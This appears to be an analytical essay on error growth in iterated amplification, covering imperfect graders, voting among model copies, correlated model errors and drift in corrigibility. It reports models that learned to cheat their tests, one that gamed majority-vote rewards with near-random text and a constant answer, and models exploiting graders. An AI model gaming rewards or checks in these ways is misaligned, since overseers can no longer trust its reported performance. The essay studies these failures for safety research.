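If 10 per cent of answers are wrong and the grader accepts every right answer but also 12 per cent of the wrong ones, 1.3 per cent of the accepted answers will be wrong. If it accepts 55 per cent of the wrong ones, that share rises to 5.8 per cent.

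Filtering is much less effective on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose the model fails 99 per cent of the time on a certain kind of question and the grader accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers. Even if the grader accepts every right answer, 83 per cent of the answers that pass are wrong. Letting the model retry until the grader accepts an answer doesn't change this share. Rajput and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues that found a similar limit on repeated attempts with an imperfect grader.

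In iterated amplification, the filter has to offset the roughly m-fold growth of errors from combining m subanswers. When p is small, filtering multiplies the failure rate by about β/(1 − r). If distillation copies the remaining labels exactly, failures shrink only if

mβ/(1 − r) < 1

With ten subquestions and no false rejects, failures would grow by a factor of about 1.2 per round if the blind spot were 0.12, and by about 5.5 if it were 0.55. For the strong checker that missed 5 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 15 per cent of right ones, the factor is about 0.6, so failures would shrink at first. They might not keep shrinking, because the mistakes that survive one round are the kind the grader misses. If the next model repeats them, the same grader will catch a smaller share next round.

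Few experiments have tested filtering with imperfect graders, and the results are mixed. Shin and colleagues' filter for addition worked well because it rejected exactly the sums that their composition rule could get wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a much weaker check, where only 25 to 39 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. Using the check to adjust each answer's weight in a vote improved training, but using it as a strict filter made the results worse. A weak grader may therefore be useful as one piece of evidence, even if developers should not let it decide alone which answers to keep.

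A few bad examples that pass the filter can also have a large effect later. In another study in the survey, six models learned from examples, only 1.2 per cent of which showed a model cheating on its tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the examples by true success instead of by passed tests prevented this, but developers can do that only if they can tell the two apart.

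### What an independent test set adds

Developers cannot tell how accurate a model is from the share of answers its grader accepts. Suppose the grader accepts 90 per cent of all answers and never rejects a right one. If it accepts 12 per cent of wrong answers (β = 0.12), the model fails on 11 per cent of questions, and 1.5 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts 55 per cent of wrong answers (β = 0.55), the model fails on 22 per cent of questions, and 14 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. A rising acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because the model may be making fewer mistakes or more convincing ones.

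Rechecking accepted answers with the same grader does not help, since it will usually accept them again. The measured error in Rajput and colleagues' system stayed near 3 per cent because the measurement missed the same errors that the checker had let through.

Even a small independent test set, with answers from a source other than the grader, would have revealed the problem. If 14 per cent of answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 would estimate the error rate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which would easily rule out 3 per cent. Estimating the blind spot, β, takes more questions because only wrong answers count. With a failure rate of 20 per cent, developers would need about 350 questions to find 70 wrong answers, and their estimate could still be off by about 12 percentage points.

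The test has to use the current model's answers, because the grader's blind spot may be much larger after training than before. The model may have improved and now make subtler mistakes, or it may have learned to exploit the grader. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of grading error at the start and end of training, and reporting results for each category of question as well as the average.

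A sample of answers large enough to measure errors may be far too small to correct them. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, auditing a random 40 per cent of answers and training on the results lowered the final error rate only from about 25 to 22 per cent, because most audits fell on questions where the checker already worked well. Using four checkers with independent blind spots lowered it to 14 per cent, but the researchers built that independence into the simulation, and real checkers may share blind spots.

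Audits can also discourage exploitation if a failed audit lowers the model's reward. Wang and colleagues found that frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones when the expected penalty was the same. Random audits were as effective, per audit, as targeted ones. However, Gupta and Joshi report that when models were trained on their own majority answers, true labels for 20 per cent of problems prevented collapse only if developers chose those problems carefully. Random audits may therefore be enough to deter a known kind of exploitation but not to supply missing knowledge.

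The test gradually stops being independent if developers train on its answers or keep changing the system until it scores well. They would need to set some questions aside and replace them from time to time, which is expensive if each answer requires a team of experts.

Developers can easily build an independent test for the permutation task. A program can find the 63rd power by looking up 63 single steps, without using any of X's answers, so developers could check X at every level. They have no equivalent test for a review of a large computer network.

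## Can voting and redundancy keep the failure rate from growing?

Voting among copies of a model can keep failures from growing, as long as the copies rarely make the same mistake. Engineers use the same remedy for unreliable computers: run a calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each run fails independently on a share p of questions, the majority fails on a share

3p² − 2p³

which is 0.03 per cent when p is 1 per cent. Ten subquestions per answer make failures about ten times as common, so a vote that makes them more than 30 times as rare would more than compensate.

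In 2016, Christiano proposed a version of this for iterated amplification and called it reliability amplification. He thought any scheme in which the model learns by imitation would need it, because reliability would otherwise fall with every round.

### Three copies and a vote

In Christiano's scheme, three copies of the model discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves any number of the three proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. Christiano models each copy as behaving well throughout with probability 1 − p and behaving as an adversary would with probability p.

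If two or three copies are bad, the vote cannot help, but the chance of this is only about 3p². The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3p. If the system then chose among the proposals at random, the bad one would win a third of the time and the failure rate would still be p. The scheme therefore works only if good copies can recognise good proposals better than chance. Let f be the probability that the bad proposal wins when one copy is bad. The new failure rate is about

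3fp + 3p²

If f is 1/6 and p is small, each vote roughly halves the failure rate. In the best case, f is zero and only the 3p² term remains.

Copies that spend time arguing have less time to think about the question, so reliability amplification costs some capability. Suppose that it divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while ordinary amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. Christiano's condition for combining them is

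Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

For capability to grow without the failure rate growing, the capability gained for each doubling of the failure rate must exceed the capability lost for each halving. For example, suppose an amplification step adds 6 units of capability and makes failures eight times as common, while a reliability step removes 1 unit and halves the failure rate. Three reliability steps return the failure rate to its original level and remove 3 units, which leaves a gain of 3. If each reliability step removed 2 units, there would be no gain.

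In the best case, R is about 1/(3p), which grows without limit as p falls, so a reliable enough starting model would satisfy the condition. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain.

### When the vote itself can fail

John von Neumann studied a similar problem in the 1950s: how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail. One of his building blocks was a majority gate, a component that outputs whichever value most of its three inputs have. Suppose the gate gives the wrong output with probability g, and each input is wrong with probability P, all independently. The output is then wrong with probability

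g + (1 − 2g)(3P² − 2P³)

Suppose the outputs of three such gates feed into another gate, and so on through many layers. If g is below 1/6 and the first inputs are right more than half the time, the error rate settles below one half, at 1.03 per cent when g is 1 per cent and 14.6 per cent when g is 10 per cent. If g is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts to one half.

In a circuit built from unreliable gates, voting cannot reduce the error rate below that of the last gate. In iterated amplification, a program can count matching answers almost perfectly, but the overseer still has to choose the subquestions and combine the answers, and can make errors at either step, as a faulty gate can.

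### Voting inside the loop

Take ten subquestions per answer, and suppose again that errors are independent, that one wrong subanswer spoils the result and that distillation copies the labels exactly. Developers could build each final answer three times, from fresh subanswers, and vote on the result. If x = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ is the failure rate of a single final answer, the next failure rate is

3x² − 2x³ ≈ 300p²

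This is smaller than p only if p is below about 0.35 per cent. Alternatively, they could ask each subquestion three times and vote on each subanswer before combining them. The next failure rate is then

1 − (1 − 3p² + 2p³)¹⁰ ≈ 30p²

which is smaller than p whenever p is below about 3.5 per cent. Both methods take 30 answers from X, but voting on subanswers tolerates a failure rate ten times as high because it removes mistakes before they combine. For a model that starts with a failure rate of 1 per cent, the results are:

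| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 9.6% | 63% | ~100% |
| Vote on final answers | 2.6% | 13% | 86% |
| Vote on every subanswer | 0.30% | 0.027% | 0.0002% |

Five copies per subquestion would raise the limit from 3.5 to about 11 per cent.

These figures assume a perfect overseer. If the overseer adds errors at a rate q when splitting questions and combining answers, voting on subanswers cannot remove them. With q at 0.1 per cent, the failure rate settles at 0.103 per cent instead of compounding as it does without votes. But if q exceeds about 0.85 per cent, the failure rate grows even with three votes per subanswer.

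Imitation errors also count toward q, so distillation would have to be far more accurate than it was in Shin and colleagues' grid experiment.

### A million steps without a mistake

Voting on small steps has worked on at least one very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used it for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, received the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

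The system kept asking until one answer led all the others by k votes. If each vote is wrong with probability p and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 1 per cent and a lead of three, this is about one in a million. The whole task would then have a 34 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of four would raise that to 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on longer stretches of work takes far more computation, because two attempts rarely match on every move.

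The actual run used a lead of three votes and made no mistakes. The system also discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted instead of repairing it. Such answers often came from confused reasoning, which tended to cause repeated errors on the same steps. In a test on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. Over the full million steps, however, when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

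The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each step had one right answer and the prompt supplied the strategy. Nobody trained a new model on the answers, so the experiment tested amplification but not distillation.

### Questions without a single right answer

Majority voting works poorly when a question has many acceptable answers. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one at random. The copies will rarely agree, and if they can't recognise one another's good answers, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent. Approval voting addresses this by letting a copy support a good answer it did not propose. An overseer can also choose subquestions with definite answers where possible, such as whether a server accepts outside connections.

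Discussion may not improve the copies' judgment, though. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges that accepted or rejected answers. No debate among them was more accurate than its strongest member alone. In the best debate, copies of one model reached 87.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.8 per cent for the same model without debate.

A long task creates another difficulty if each copy has its own plan. Suppose three copies propose different first steps for moving a company to a new network. Choosing one step commits the group to that copy's plan, and if that copy later fails, the others may not know how to continue. Christiano proposes that the copies write a shared plan that any of them could carry out. The Towers of Hanoi system avoided this problem because every prompt contained the same strategy and the full state of the puzzle.

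Christiano also assumes that the copies have similar abilities. A single bad copy that is much more capable than the others could persuade them to accept its proposal. Even if it can't, it could tip the vote between the other copies' two proposals toward the one with a flaw too subtle for them to see. Copies of the same model have equal abilities, but they are also likely to fail on the same questions. Different models would have more varied weaknesses, but the strongest might dominate the discussion.

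### Errors that the copies share

Let c be the share of a copy's errors that all the other copies make too. However many copies vote, these errors remain, on a share cp of questions. The next round of amplification then multiplies them by about m, so when p is small,

next failure rate ≈ mcp

Failures therefore shrink only if c is below 1/m. With ten subquestions per answer, that means fewer than one error in ten can be common to all the copies. If c is 20 per cent, a failure rate of 0.01 per cent roughly doubles each round and reaches about 1.4 per cent after seven rounds with three voters, or about 1.3 per cent with an unlimited number. Even when c is below the limit, shared errors lower the starting failure rate that voting can handle. If c is 5 per cent, three-way votes on subanswers keep failures from growing only if p starts below about 1.9 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent when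 no errors are shared.

Copies of X have the same weights and differ only in the random choices they make while writing an answer. Voting can remove errors caused by those choices, but not errors that X learned in training. If X learned from the misinformed overseer that disguised attacks are routine software updates, three copies will all let the same attack through.

Distillation also tends to raise c, because it removes random mistakes more easily than systematic ones. Distillation and voting therefore remove mostly the same errors, so their benefits do not simply multiply.

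Voting increases the failure rate on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy fails 70 per cent of the time on a question, a vote among three copies fails 78 per cent of the time, and a vote among 15 fails 95 per cent of the time. A reader of Christiano's proposal raised this objection and suggested a partial answer, that security amplification is meant to handle such questions, while reliability amplification is for failures that could occur on any question. The reader also asked why a model would fail in a way that did not depend on the question. Random slips in sampling are one example, but many of a language model's errors depend on the question.

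Developers could train several models separately and have them vote. Lee and colleagues did this in their experiments on self-labelling, with each model generating its own training data. When they trained all the models on the same generated data instead, voting worked less well on problems unlike those in training. In iterated amplification, separate training would multiply the work of producing labels, and all the models would still learn any mistake the overseer made consistently.

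### How often different models fail together

Even models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

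Such agreement can make a vote less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

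More voters add little once errors are correlated. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which examines groups of models that process images, gives the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors. If ρ is 0.5, 15 votes are equivalent to fewer than two independent votes, and adding more votes never raises that number above two.

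*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a majority vote has a lowest possible failure rate whenever errors are positively correlated. In its model, one common factor makes a question easier or harder for all the voters, and each voter also has independent noise. With unlimited voters, each failing at rate p, the vote fails at the rate

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and ρ is now the correlation between the voters' underlying scores. If ρ is 0.5, a failure rate of 5 per cent falls to 1 per cent, and a failure rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.05 per cent. The share of errors that survives drops from 20 to 5 per cent, so under this theory a sufficiently reliable starting model could satisfy the condition c < 1/m.

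*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a similar model to votes from 28 language models. It uses the result to choose how many votes an answer should need when false accepts and false rejects are not equally harmful. For example, if missing an attack is worse than a false alarm, an overseer could flag a log line on a minority vote, but this would also raise more false alarms.

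Real models appear to fail together more often than this theory predicts. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A common-factor statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted about 2 per cent. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, so developers have to measure that directly. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and some may have wrong answer keys. But any system that only selects among the models' answers would fail on all 17.

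Chen's results for a smaller group allow a rough estimate of c. Fifteen models from nine providers all failed on the same 3.3 per cent of questions from a mixed set of benchmarks, while the best model failed on 7.7 per cent. About 43 per cent of the best model's failures were shared by the whole group. On a harder benchmark, the share was 20 per cent. Both figures are well above the limit of 10 per cent for ten subquestions, even though these were different models, not copies of one. However, models that fail together do not always give the same wrong answer, and an overseer who sees them disagree could leave the question unanswered, which would not show up in a count of shared failures.

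The same reasoning applies when developers combine voting with other protections. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if the failures coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods, including iterated amplification, and tentatively conclude that many weaknesses are common to several methods.

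### Models trained on their own majority answers

Developers can also reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. This tests whether voting alone, without an overseer, can supply reliable labels over long training runs.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Accuracy on new problems peaked at about double the original model's, and on two of three training sets the gains matched those from training on true answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which guaranteed a unanimous vote. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some questions with known answers.

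In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in nearly all the settings they tried, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that, of the combinations of model and subject tested, only a mathematics-specialised model trained on mathematics remained stable under prolonged majority-vote training.

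He and colleagues explain the collapse with a theorem about a single question. If the most common answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, the model eventually gives that answer every time, whether or not it is right. In a related experiment, they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence in its answers. The model's top answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three problems.

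This theorem does not explain the early gains, because a model that only became more certain of its existing answers could not correct them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, suggest that the gains come from training on many questions at once. They found that a question's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. Most of the change came from the other questions in the batch, so right labels on those questions could correct a wrong majority answer. Among 134 hard problems outside the training set, the majority answer was wrong on 66 before training. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected by chance.

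Wilson and colleagues then changed some of the true grades and compared the resulting training update with the correct one. On their scale, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means they point in partly opposite directions.

| Share of grades reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
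| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The common rule reversed the grades of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, so all the errors pushed the model toward shorter answers. The errors in majority votes behaved like the random errors, which explains why they did so little harm at first. (Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error.)

Even so, true labels eventually gave better results. On a standard set of 500 problems, majority labels raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while true labels raised it to 84.5 per cent. Over nine steps of training, the errors from majority labels accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would have.

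These results probably depend on the subject. An arithmetic slip on one problem may have little in common with a slip on another, but if X treats every disguised attack as a software update, the wrong labels all push training in the same direction. Majority voting would then fail the way the common rule did.

### Hidden error amplification

The forum writer lucarade argued that errors would grow even if reliability amplification worked as intended. The argument is about corrigibility, roughly a model's willingness to help its operators and accept correction from them. Copies of a model X can vote out any incorrigible behaviour they recognise. But if X has a small flaw that the copies don't recognise, it will affect thousands of their answers in different ways, and the next model will learn from all of them.

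Lucarade expected such flaws to arise because X learns from examples of corrigible behaviour without necessarily learning the idea behind them. Each round's voters would judge answers by the standard they learned from the previous round, which might already have drifted. Voting would then keep X close to the latest standard, but not to the original one. Christiano listed a more general version of this danger in *Prize for probable problems*.

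The first part of the argument fits the condition on c, since hidden errors are the ones that all the copies share, but it does not show that these errors are common enough to exceed the limit of 1/m. The second part implies slower growth than lucarade's term suggests. Lucarade compared the drift to a random walk with thousands of tiny steps per round, in which 100 times as many steps typically take the model only ten times as far. Drift would be faster if every round pushed X in the same direction, and much faster if each error produced several more, but the argument does not establish which of these would happen.

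Developers could slow the drift by judging some answers against a fixed standard, such as the original overseer's decisions, instead of relying only on the newest copies. Lucarade replies that if people could check everything the system produced, it could not become much more capable than they are. But people could still check a random sample of the smaller steps. This would reveal drift that a person can detect and the copies no longer can, but not mistakes that the original overseer would also have missed.
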